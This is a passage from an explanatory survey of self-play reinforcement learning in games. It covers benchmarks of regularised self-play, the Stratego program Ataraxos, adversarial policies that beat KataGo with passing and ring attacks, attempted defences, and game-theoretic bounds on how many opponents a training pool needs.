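The games were Liar's Dice, in which players bluff about hidden dice, and two versions each of Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, small board games in which players can't see each other's moves. The two versions differ in what happens when a player tries an occupied square. For every combination of game and algorithm, the team tried 50 settings three times each, then reran the best five ten times with new random seeds so that a lucky first run could not decide the result. This took 7,000 runs in total,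 each lasting 10 million steps.

By exact exploitability, the three generic methods did best and were roughly level with one another. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did badly in three of the games. In Dark Hex it sometimes found an exact equilibrium, but the same settings failed with other random seeds. ESCHER was never competitive. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar picture. The table shows the average payoff per game, with a win worth 1, to magnetic mirror descent against four of the others:

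| Game | PPO | NFSP | ESCHER | PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries an occupied square loses the turn.

Rudolph and colleagues say that this does not establish their hypothesis. Four of the five games are very similar, and the ranking of the algorithms varied even among these five. They tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, and any of the dozens of later variants might have done better. The settings they searched may also have suited some algorithms more than others. Because the team expected the pool-based methods to lose and also did the tuning, it published every run and released its code so that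 others could look for better settings.

The training budget also matters, since preliminary tests suggested that every algorithm was still improving after 10 million steps. A fixed budget particularly disadvantages PSRO, which must divide it among successive best responses, while PPO uses all of it to improve a single network. The comparison is strong evidence for regularised self-play on a modest budget, but it does not show how much of the success came from the regularisation, because it includes no version of PPO without the randomness bonus.

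### When the pull helps and when it gets in the way

Savcı's experiments do include plain self-play, in four board games without hidden information. Each agent trained for 1,000 updates, or 10,000 in Hex, without any search. Savcı then froze it and trained a new opponent against it for 400 updates. The table gives the new opponent's win rate, averaged over eight runs, so a lower figure means an agent that is harder to exploit:

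| Game | Running average (GARIP) | Snapshots (R-NaD) | Fixed reference | Plain self-play | Average opponent, no pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 43% | 44% | 76% | 79% | 86% |
| Othello | 55% | 67% | 92% | 94% | 86% |
| Animal Shogi | 43% | 52% | 87% | 25% | 58% |
| Hex | 92% | 89% | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Moving references helped a great deal in Connect Four and Othello. But in Animal Shogi, a Japanese chess variant on a 3×4 board, plain self-play produced the least exploitable agent, which also beat the GARIP agent in 59% of games and lost 40%. Savcı thinks plain self-play was already converging there, so the pull towards the references only held it back. The new opponent's win rate against the plain agent fell from 52% to 35% to 28% as training went on. In Connect Four it fell only from 90% to 82%, which Savcı takes as a sign of cycling. All the Hex agents played too badly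 for a meaningful comparison.

The pattern makes sense, but the evidence for cycling in Connect Four is indirect. An agent that learns slowly, or that keeps the same weakness throughout, would also produce a nearly flat curve. Playing the checkpoints against one another would distinguish these possibilities. The experiment is also tiny compared with serious game programs, and an exploiter trained for more than 400 updates might beat agents that look robust here.

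The fixed reference did barely better than plain self-play in Connect Four and much worse in Animal Shogi. This seems to contradict Rudolph and colleagues, but they tuned each algorithm in each game, while Savcı compared the methods in these games at a single set of standard settings. The games also differ, and because the best policy in Connect Four need not randomise, a lasting pull towards random moves does direct harm there. Adding a fixed pull without tuning it may well produce a worse agent.

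### Ataraxos

*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) applies regularised self-play to full-sized Stratego. It reports that its program, Ataraxos, reached "vastly superhuman" play for a few thousand dollars, whereas projects costing millions had fallen short of the best humans. According to Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, the work appeared in *Nature* on September 30, 2026, and Ataraxos also beat top players in other strategy games.

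Ataraxos learned by playing itself, with regularisation that weakened over time. Maidment and colleagues credit part of its success to the power-law schedule, which multiplies the regularisation strength by (1 + Cx)^(−k) once a fraction x of training is complete, where C and k are constants. With C = 100 and k = 1, the strength halves in the first 1% of training, drops to 9% of its starting value after a tenth, and reaches 1% by the end. A linear schedule would still have 90% left after a tenth. The weak regularisation that remains late in training keeps the policy mixing its moves and does little harm to its play.

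The learning steps also shrank, to help the program avoid cycling, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026). Ataraxos needed 163 million training games, about a thirty-fourth as many as DeepNash. During a match, it uses a second network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces and tests candidate moves against those guesses. The results therefore don't show how strong the trained policy is without search.

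Ataraxos then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* reports that the program kept the same strategy throughout and that Niemeijer knew it would not adapt, so he could look for weaknesses from game to game. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. Niemeijer's knowledge also makes the match a better test of robustness than most, since ordinary opponents have less reason to look for weaknesses.

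### Is an opponent pool still necessary?

These results undermine the claim that self-play needs a pool of past opponents to stop cycling. In small games, mathematical analysis shows that a pull towards a reference can stop it. In five larger games, regularised learners that play only against their current selves are less exploitable than the standard pool-based methods at the same budget. Ataraxos shows that the approach scales to a game in which more expensive efforts had failed.

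Opponent pools may still be useful, because they can contain opponents that the agent itself would never become, such as AlphaStar's exploiters. Neither Rudolph and colleagues nor Savcı compared regularised self-play with a league of that kind. Developers can also combine the two methods by pulling the policy towards a reference while it plays some of its games against old versions of itself.

Stopping the cycle also guarantees less in a large game than in a small one. The theorems about regularised equilibria, like those about cycling, assume exact payoffs, but a network has only estimates from its own games, so it can stop cycling and still have blind spots.

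Exact exploitability checks have so far covered only games much smaller than those that matter most. The largest of Rudolph and colleagues' games has about 29 billion states, while Stratego has 10^535, too many for the same calculation. Match results are a poor substitute. Niemeijer averaged −0.7 per game against Ataraxos, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. An opponent who copied the program's play would average 0, so his result places no useful lower limit on its exploitability. A person has only a few weeks and a few dozen games to find a weakness, while a program trained to find one can play millions.

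## Blind spots: losing to opponents never met in training

The informal case for self-play also depends on the agent beating opponents it never met in training. Researchers have tested this on simulated robots and superhuman Go programs by freezing the agent and training a second program solely to beat it. The second program often won most of its games while playing very badly by ordinary standards.

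### Winning by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked the simulated wrestlers and other agents that Bansal and colleagues had released. These agents had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps against random old versions of their opponents, the usual protection against forgetting. Gleave and colleagues froze each agent and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The adversary could play unlimited games against its victim but had no access to the victim's network.

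In one game, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games against the runner, while an adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and seeing it there made the runner move badly.

To confirm this, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed, typical reading in place of the blocker's real position. This masked runner beat the adversary in 99% of games. It lost 78% of games against the ordinary blocker, doing worse than the normal runner had, because it could no longer see what it had to avoid. The four players form a strategic cycle in which the adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, the ordinary blocker beats the masked runner, and the masked runner beats the adversary.

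Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliarity alone did not cause the failure. The adversary must have found particular postures that disrupted the runner. Adversaries did not always succeed. In a sumo game where a player who falls loses, one learned to kneel in the middle. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others this adversary did worse than ordinary opponents.

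With further training against the adversary, the runner learned to beat it. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack and found a new adversary that won by physically getting in the runner's way.

All these agents moved much worse than people do, so their weaknesses might have come from generally poor play. Testing a superhuman program would settle the question.

### Two attacks on KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. Its strength depends on its visits, roughly the number of continuations it examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimates that, at 4,096 visits, the strongest network of 2022 was already far better than any human.

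They froze that network and trained an adversary from scratch, with these changes to ordinary self-play:

- The adversary learned only from its own moves, since copying KataGo's would have taught it to play like KataGo.
- When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but not see its parameters.
- It first met old, weak versions of KataGo, and moved on to stronger ones with more search as it began to win.

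The first attack that the adversary learned exploited how a Go game ends. The game ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo uses, any stones still on the board then count as alive. The adversary scattered weak stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo treated them as dead and passed, the adversary passed too, and KataGo's territory did not count. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

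The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games, and KataGo played about as well as before. A new adversary trained against the patched program learned the ring attack.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary places a small group where KataGo will surround it with a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, which a human amateur would do without difficulty. Instead it plays elsewhere, usually estimating its chance of winning at over 99%, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the whole ring.

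This adversary won every game when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. KataGo's exploitability is therefore at least about 0.95, close to that of a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock. More search lowered the adversary's win rate only slowly. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

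The attack also works on other programs. Without any retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the team learned the method by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several more Go programs in the same way. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had found the weakness before.

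### A strategic cycle without cycling or forgetting

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form a strategic cycle. This cycle could exist even if KataGo's training never cycled, because the program may have improved steadily without ever playing an opponent like the adversary.

The published name of the ring attack, the "cyclic attack", refers to the closed loop of stones on the board, not to a strategic cycle. The passing attack involves no such loop, but it is also part of a strategic cycle because its adversary loses to amateurs too.

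KataGo's own ratings would not have revealed either weakness. According to its training page, the project rates its networks on games against various other KataGo networks, partly to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none of them plays the ring attack.

Each version of KataGo seems to have had its own weak points. The finished adversary did badly against a checkpoint from early in KataGo's training, so an old version could beat an opponent that the new one could not. But an adversary trained against that early checkpoint had beaten it, and then did badly against later versions. So although the first result looks like forgetting, it gives no reason to think that KataGo had once learned to judge rings correctly and then lost the skill.

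### Three attempts at a defence

If KataGo loses to the ring attack only because it never met the attack in training, training on the attack should help. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of doing this, as well as a different type of neural network. They froze each defended program and trained new attackers against it. The table gives the attackers' win rates and their training compute as a share of the defender's. Every attacker used 600 visits per move.

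| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Seeded positions (December 2023) | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Seeded positions (December 2023) | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Seeded positions (December 2023) | Ring attack, retrained | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
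| Seeded positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Seeded positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
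| Transformer network | Ring attack, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The original attack used 10% of KataGo's training compute by Tseng and colleagues' calculation and 14% in the earlier paper, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

#### Seeded positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-made positions in which a ring attack was already under way. As Go players found other versions of the attack, Wu added positions for those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

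The original adversary lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits. But after further training, which used about half as much compute as its original training, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise on newer networks, and one attacker exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can take one back. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position of the whole board, and the attacker arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group that had looked dead then survives. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, eight times the 64 that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play, but it did much worse when KataGo searched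 further.

Wu added the gift attack and the latest ring attack to the training positions in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker that builds a larger, oblong ring, and it won 56% of games against the May 2024 network even when the network used 65,536 visits. The added positions had not removed the weakness, but they had made attacks harder. The undefended network had lost 72% of its games with more than a hundred times as many visits.

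#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence replaced hand-made positions with a series of live opponents. Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 network and the original ring adversary. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the newest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved defender. After nine rounds, the defender was somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The 2022 network beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits, a lead of about 115 Elo points.

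The defenders did not forget how to beat earlier attackers. With 16 visits or more, each defender usually beat both the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to a store of training games large enough to hold data from every previous round. The attackers could also still beat earlier defenders. In a table of all versions against all others, both sides therefore made the kind of progress that Cliff and Miller had hoped to see in their pursuers and evaders.

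Yet the final defender still lost to new opponents. Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the original adversary, from before it discovered the ring attack, and trained it against the final defender alone. It found a form of the ring attack that none of the eight earlier attackers had used, and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its training took just under 5% of the compute used to train the defender. The defender could still beat all eight earlier attackers, so forgetting cannot explain this loss.

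At 4,096 visits the same attacker won only 4% of games, so the nine rounds had made the defender harder to beat. The new attack depends on the defender making an elementary blunder, filling the last empty point next to its own stones, and a deeper search usually avoids it. But the last attacker in the series, which had far more training, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

The series also shows that a failed attack does not mean the defender is robust. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did rather badly against the defenders they trained on, but the final attacker beat all of those defenders. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training.

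The experiment was a single series, and every attacker in it descended from the same adversary. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, which limited how many attacks the defender could practise against. To a human player, the attacks differ only slightly and are about equally hard to defend against.

#### A different network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs probably all used convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network combines information from neighbouring points on the board, so connecting distant points takes many layers. This is a plausible cause of their vulnerability, because a ring of stones can stretch across much of the board. In a transformer, the type of network used in language models, every point can exchange information with every other point in a single layer.

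Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer to play Go entirely by self-play. It needed 32,768 visits to play at the level of top humans, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes it as "just shy of superhuman" at that setting. It beat human professionals in two games out of three. The original ring adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After retraining, the adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits.

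The 467% in the table overstates the compute this attack needed, because the defender had trained very little and the figure includes the original adversary's training. The retraining alone took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer, which is still a much larger share than in the attacks on KataGo. The transformer was also a weaker player than KataGo, so the result does not show how an equally strong transformer would do, but it does rule out convolution as the only cause of the weakness.

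### Why a superhuman program misjudges a ring

Wu gives two connected reasons in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI, and the Logic of Programming* (2026): rings are rare in self-play, and rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups fail on them.

His example concerns eyes, which are empty points enclosed by a group. A group with two real eyes is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. An eye is false if the stones around it are not securely connected, so the owner may eventually have to fill it in. As a rough rule, an eye away from the edge is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But if a group loops back on itself, its stones may be connected the long way round, and two eyes that look false by this rule then keep the group alive. Human players also misapply the rule to such groups at first, but usually understand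 the exception once someone explains it.

The eye rule cannot fully explain the ring attack, because it makes a safe group look dead, whereas in that attack KataGo usually mistakes a doomed group for a safe one. But it shows how a network could learn something that is right in almost every game and wrong on rings. The gift attack fits the same pattern. The network's input marks the moves that the repetition rule forbids, but most likely the rule matters so rarely in that shape that training never taught the network to account for it.

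Self-play can also leave a mistake of this kind uncorrected. If both copies of a program evaluate a ring as safe, neither tries to capture it, so the games don't expose the error. Tseng and colleagues suspect that an opponent with the same strength and way of thinking discourages exploration.

A lack of examples only partly explains these failures. Seeded positions did correct many errors, and more varied games would help, but the defenders in the nine-round experiment saw a great many rings and still failed on slightly different ones. Wu points out that capturing races in Go vary in the number of empty points around each group, the size of its eyes, the number of groups involved and much else. Every combination can occur with a ring. If a network learns each case nearly separately, an attacker needs to find only one that the training games missed.

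The researchers who found the ring attack also looked for signs of the problem inside KataGo by comparing the network's responses to a position containing a ring and to the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The responses were similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few parts of layer 26. Training on ring positions changed those same parts. This suggests that a small part of the network handles rings in a distinct way, but it does not show what rule the network applies.

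The type of network still seems to matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on the same million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other replaced some convolutional layers with transformer layers. Each network then played the ring adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%.

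Both networks learned from human games, so self-play cannot account for the difference. The convolutional network's losses also show that a program can have the weakness without training by self-play. But Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against the mixed network. In Tseng and colleagues' experiment, retraining turned an attack that hardly ever beat a transformer into one that won most games, so the 24% may be a poor guide to how well a retrained adversary would do.

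The evidence best fits a combination of causes. Networks learn rules about groups that hold for ordinary shapes, and self-play seldom produces the games that would correct those rules. The architecture also affects how easily a network learns the exceptions.

### KataGo in 2026 and Shin Jinseo's win

Wu said in the March 2026 interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because the network will continue to misjudge some unusual combinations of a large enough ring and particular surroundings.

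KataGo has also become generally stronger. By 2026 its public training run had produced about 95 million games, and a larger network from outside contributors joined the run in April. In the summer the project released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights but does not mention rings. Tseng and colleagues' experiments stop at the May 2024 network, so their win rates cannot be applied to these newer versions. However, they also defeated a transformer, so the change of network may not have solved the problem.

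In July 2026, Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a series in Seoul. Other people had already beaten KataGo with the ring attack, a different kind of achievement from his, so PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* was wrong to describe him as the first person to defeat the program.

Shin played with a two-stone handicap, which gave him a substantial lead before KataGo's first move. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that KataGo ran on four graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours. Shin said he had never won with two stones in practice, only with three. In the first game he tried to avoid fighting and keep his early lead, but he lost after one slip in the middle of the game let KataGo force a battle that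 it won. He won the next two games. 강 (2026), in *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*, gives the margin in the last game as 11.5 points after 221 moves.

Neither account mentions a ring or any other trick. An exceptionally strong player kept enough of a head start to win, as a handicap is meant to allow, and three games are too few to measure the gap precisely. The expert who used the ring attack gave KataGo a nine-stone head start and still won, because the extra stones did not stop it from misjudging the danger to its ring.

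## How much of the strategy space must training cover?

A Go program that had learned to beat eight different attackers still lost to one it had not met. Whether eighty attackers would have been enough depends on what the training opponents have to cover, and coverage can refer to:

- the policies in the pool: how many there are and how differently they play
- the outcomes that those policies can produce, singly or in mixtures
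- the positions that come up in the training games

A large pool of players can still cover little of the game. A thousand near-copies of a player who always chooses rock have a single pattern of results, while three players, one who always chooses rock, one paper and one scissors, cover the whole game. KataGo's games against itself included an enormous number of positions, but very few contained a ring of stones.

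### A small pool can be enough

In 1994 Ingo Althöfer, and separately Richard Lipton and Neal Young, proved that a good mixture needs few policies compared with the number of strategies in a game. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has N pure strategies. For any error e, there is a list of about

ln N / (2e²)

policies that, played with equal probability, guarantees a payoff within e of the best anyone can guarantee.

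To prove it, we draw k policies at random from an equilibrium mixture. Against any one opposing strategy, each draw's expected payoff is at least the value of the game. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the average payoff of the k draws falls more than e below that value is at most exp(−2ke²). With N opposing strategies, the probability that this happens against at least one of them is at most N exp(−2ke²). This bound is below 1 once k exceeds ln N / (2e²), so some list of k policies has an average payoff no more than e below the value against every opposing strategy.

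| Game | Pure strategies | Policies for an error of 0.1 | Policies for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 3 | 55 | 5,500 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 10^567 | 65,000 | 6.5 million |

An error of 0.1 here is an exploitability of 0.2 when payoffs run from −1 to 1. The bound is larger than necessary for both games. Rock-paper-scissors needs only three policies, and tic-tac-toe needs only one, because it is a game of perfect information and so has an optimal policy that never randomises.

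The logarithm also helps less than it seems to in large games. A pure strategy picks a move for every situation, so ln N grows in proportion to the number of situations. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, and the formula gives an even larger number of policies. A single perfect policy would be enough there too, however.

The proof doesn't show how to find the list, because it draws the list from an equilibrium that the developer doesn't have. It also applies to the mixture itself, not to an agent trained against it. A learner that faces rock, paper and scissors equally often scores 0 on average whatever it plays, so it gets no signal about how to mix, even though its opponents include every move. It has to maximize its worst average score against the three, because only the even mixture avoids losing on average to any of them.

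### How long the search can take

The double oracle algorithm builds a pool of strategies by repeatedly adding a best response to the pool's equilibrium, and it may have to add every strategy in the game before it stops. In *A New Algorithm for Generating Equilibria in Massive Zero-Sum Games*, Zinkevich, Bowling and Burch (2007) looked for a limit that depends on how much skill a game involves. They imagine a line of Go players in which each one beats everybody further back at least 75% of the time. The line would probably be much shorter for Monopoly, and shorter still for tic-tac-toe. They define a game's range of skill as the length of the longest possible line of strategies in which each beats all those behind it by more than a set margin ε on average.

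To use this measure, they changed the algorithm so that each newcomer maximises its worst result against the individual members of the pool. By von Neumann's theorem, that worst result equals the exploitability of the pool's safest mixture. As long as that exploitability exceeds ε, the newcomer beats every member by more than ε and joins the front of the line. The algorithm must therefore stop before the line exceeds the range of skill.

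In rock-paper-scissors, a pool that starts with rock adds paper first. The next policy plays paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third, which beats both rock and paper by a third of a point on average. Each later policy wins by a third of the previous margin, so with six policies the pool's least exploitable mixture has an exploitability below 0.01. Plain double oracle reaches zero exploitability here with three policies, but in general the number it needs has no such limit.

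Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen (2008), in *On Range of Skill*, proved that the lines can be very long even in a game as simple as tic-tac-toe. The longest line in which each strategy beats all those behind it in every game, whoever starts, has between 104,615 and 131,840 strategies. To build a long line, they put the possible endings of the game in order and gave each strategy one ending to aim for. When two of these strategies meet, the one aiming for the later ending wins.

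Hansen and colleagues also examined the simplified version of Texas hold'em poker that Zinkevich and colleagues had solved to within 0.01 small bets per hand, where a small bet is the lowest stake. At that precision, the range of skill is at least 294,000, so the guaranteed limit on the number of rounds is at least that high, but the algorithm took 298. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is very attractive in practice, but that the range of skill does not convincingly explain why it works so well.

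However, Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, construct games in which double oracle needs exponentially many rounds. When the game is written out as a full tree of possible moves, this happens only if the algorithm breaks ties between equally good choices in the least helpful way. Rules for moving from one state to the next can describe a game much more briefly, and the number of rounds can be exponential in the length of that description however the algorithm breaks ties. The paper also gives a game in which an exact equilibrium requires exponentially many policies but a few are enough for an approximate one. Like the slow cases of fictitious play, these games were constructed, so they can't be used to predict how long a search will take in chess or poker.

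### Mixing at each decision

Some of the difficulty comes from choosing one policy before the game starts and keeping to it. Suppose two players play 100 rounds of matching pennies, and one of them secretly picks one of 100 deterministic policies with equal probability. An opponent who knows the list can predict each move by following the majority of the policies that fit the moves so far. Every wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining policies, so the opponent is wrong at most six times and finishes at least 88 points ahead. A player who instead chooses "heads" or "tails" at random with equal probability in every round needs only those two policies and cannot be exploited.

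*XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) built this idea into double oracle. Its algorithm, extensive-form double oracle, collects every action that any pool member would take in each situation. It then solves the smaller game in which players may use only those actions, mixing them freely in each situation, and adds a best response to the pool. Every round except the last adds a new action in some situation, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of situations in the game. The corresponding limit for ordinary double oracle is the number of complete strategies, which is exponentially larger.

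Their example consists of two games of rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 chooses one, both players learn the choice, and they play it once. A complete strategy for player 2 specifies a move for each game, so there are nine. An even mixture of "rock in both", "paper in both" and "scissors in both" is unexploitable. Yet when McAleer and colleagues ran the ordinary method 150 times from random starting pools, with exact best responses, it added all nine strategies in 122 of the runs. Each best response combines whichever moves currently look best in the two games, so the pool fills up with combinations such as rock in one and paper in the other. With ten games, there would be 59,049 combinations. Under XDO, the three strategies that play the same move in both games already supply every move in every situation.

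In six-card Leduc poker, the ordinary method was still much more exploitable after 150 rounds than XDO was after 7. But each XDO round takes more work, because the smaller game contains every combination of the actions found so far. When neural networks replaced exact calculation, XDO still beat both PSRO and neural fictitious self-play in a version of Leduc with 20 copies of every action, but by less, because solving the smaller game used up much of the training experience.

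The number of rounds also leaves out the work needed to solve each smaller game. XDO halves its permitted error each time it solves the smaller game accurately enough, and each halving roughly quadruples the steps needed. After ten halvings, a solution takes about a million times as long as at the start. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) shows that in the worst case the number of halvings grows with the size of the game, so the total work can still be exponential. In a sequential version of the soldier-allocation game Blotto, XDO remained clearly more exploitable than the paper's own method even after visiting more than a million situations.

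### Covering outcomes

The number of policies in a pool is a poor measure of its coverage if many of them get the same results. Balduzzi and colleagues instead measure a pool by its gamescape. Each policy has a row of payoffs against all the members of the pool, and mixing policies averages their rows. The gamescape is the set of all rows that such mixtures can produce. In rock-paper-scissors, the rows (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0) are the corners of a triangle, and the equilibrium's row, (0, 0, 0), is at its centre. Duplicates don't count, because adding another scissors player adds no new corner to the triangle.

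The gamescape of a transitive game is a line, and cycles add dimensions. If 101 policies form one cycle, in which each beats the next, loses to the previous one and draws with the rest, the gamescape has 100 dimensions, which corresponds to 50 separate disc games.

In terms of the gamescape, a pool is also complete enough if, for every strategy in the full game, some mixture of pool members gets the same results against all opponents. An agent that at least breaks even against each member then at least breaks even against everybody, since its payoff against any outsider is an average of its payoffs against members. The pool of rock, paper and scissors meets this condition, but the eight ring attackers did not, since the defender could beat all of them and still lost to another attacker.

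A developer can't tell from the pool whether the condition holds. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a policy that seems to lose to everything may belong to a cycle whose other members are missing from the pool. Without further assumptions about the game, a developer can't draw strong conclusions about the rest of the strategy space from a finite pool.

"Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games" proves that enlarging the gamescape never hurts. Suppose two developers each choose the best mixture of policies in their own pools. If one gamescape contains the other, the developer with the larger one at least breaks even against the other developer, and does at least as well as the other against any third pool. But enlarging the gamescape may not make the mixture safer. In the disc game, a small triangle of policies around the centre already contains the equilibrium. The mixture from a larger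 triangle is no harder to exploit, but the larger triangle's version of paper more reliably beats an opponent who always plays rock.

### Training for diversity

To turn this into a training goal, Balduzzi and colleagues define the effective diversity of a pool as

Σ p_i × p_j × max(f(i, j), 0)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of members, and p_i is the weight of member i in the pool's equilibrium, so only wins between members that the equilibrium uses count. A pool of rock, paper and scissors has an effective diversity of 1/3, which drops to 0 if the pool gains a move that beats all three.

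Their algorithm, rectified PSRO, increases this quantity. It takes each member that the equilibrium uses and trains it only against members it beats or draws with. In the disc game, training rock against scissors pushes it outwards and enlarges the triangle, while training it against paper makes it more like scissors and shrinks the triangle.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared four methods on two highly cyclic games: Blotto with three battlefields and ten units, and a smooth variant called differentiable Lotto. Rectified PSRO performed best at every training budget they report. The two standard pool methods, training against the pool's equilibrium and training against all its members equally, performed about equally well, and the final agent from self-play did worst. When they treated every version from the self-play run as a pool, that pool was still worst in Lotto but slightly outperformed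 the two standard pool methods in Blotto.

This evidence is limited. Blotto at this size is a tiny game, with only 66 ways to divide ten units among three battlefields. The researchers scored the pools against one another, which measures relative strength and not exploitability. They also counted only best responses, leaving out the computation needed to play all the pool members against each other.

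Ignoring weaknesses can also leave a pool incomplete. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that beats each of the others by 0.4. Once the pool holds rock, paper and scissors, ordinary double oracle adds the fourth move, since it earns 0.4 against the even mixture and nothing else earns more than 0. Under rectified training, rock practises equally against rock and scissors. It earns 0.5 on average if it stays rock and only 0.4 if it switches to the fourth move. The same holds for paper and scissors, so the algorithm stops with a pool that loses 0.4 per game to a single move. The paper adds that AlphaStar's developers found fixing weaknesses more useful than building on strengths.

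Their own measure of diversity is the expected size of a random subset of the pool, drawn in a way that favours members with dissimilar results. They prove that raising this measure enlarges the gamescape. They also report that their method was no more exploitable than existing versions of PSRO in any of the tens of games they tested, and less exploitable in most.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *A-PSRO* that more varied policies do not guarantee progress towards an equilibrium. They instead shift the current mixture slightly towards whichever pure strategy most reduces its exploitability. If the mixture is all rock, for example, the best response is paper, which is just as exploitable. But moving 10% of the weight to scissors reduces the exploitability from 1 to 0.8, because scissors beats paper. They prove that such a step exists whenever the mixture is not an equilibrium. However,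 the guarantee does not carry over to games like Go, because each step requires an exact best response.

### What extra opponents buy

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022), a single agent trained against n opponents that differed only in their random starting parameters. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the agent, so the run took n + 1 times as many steps as self-play. The researchers then froze the agent and trained new attackers against it for 50 million steps, twice as long as the agent had trained.

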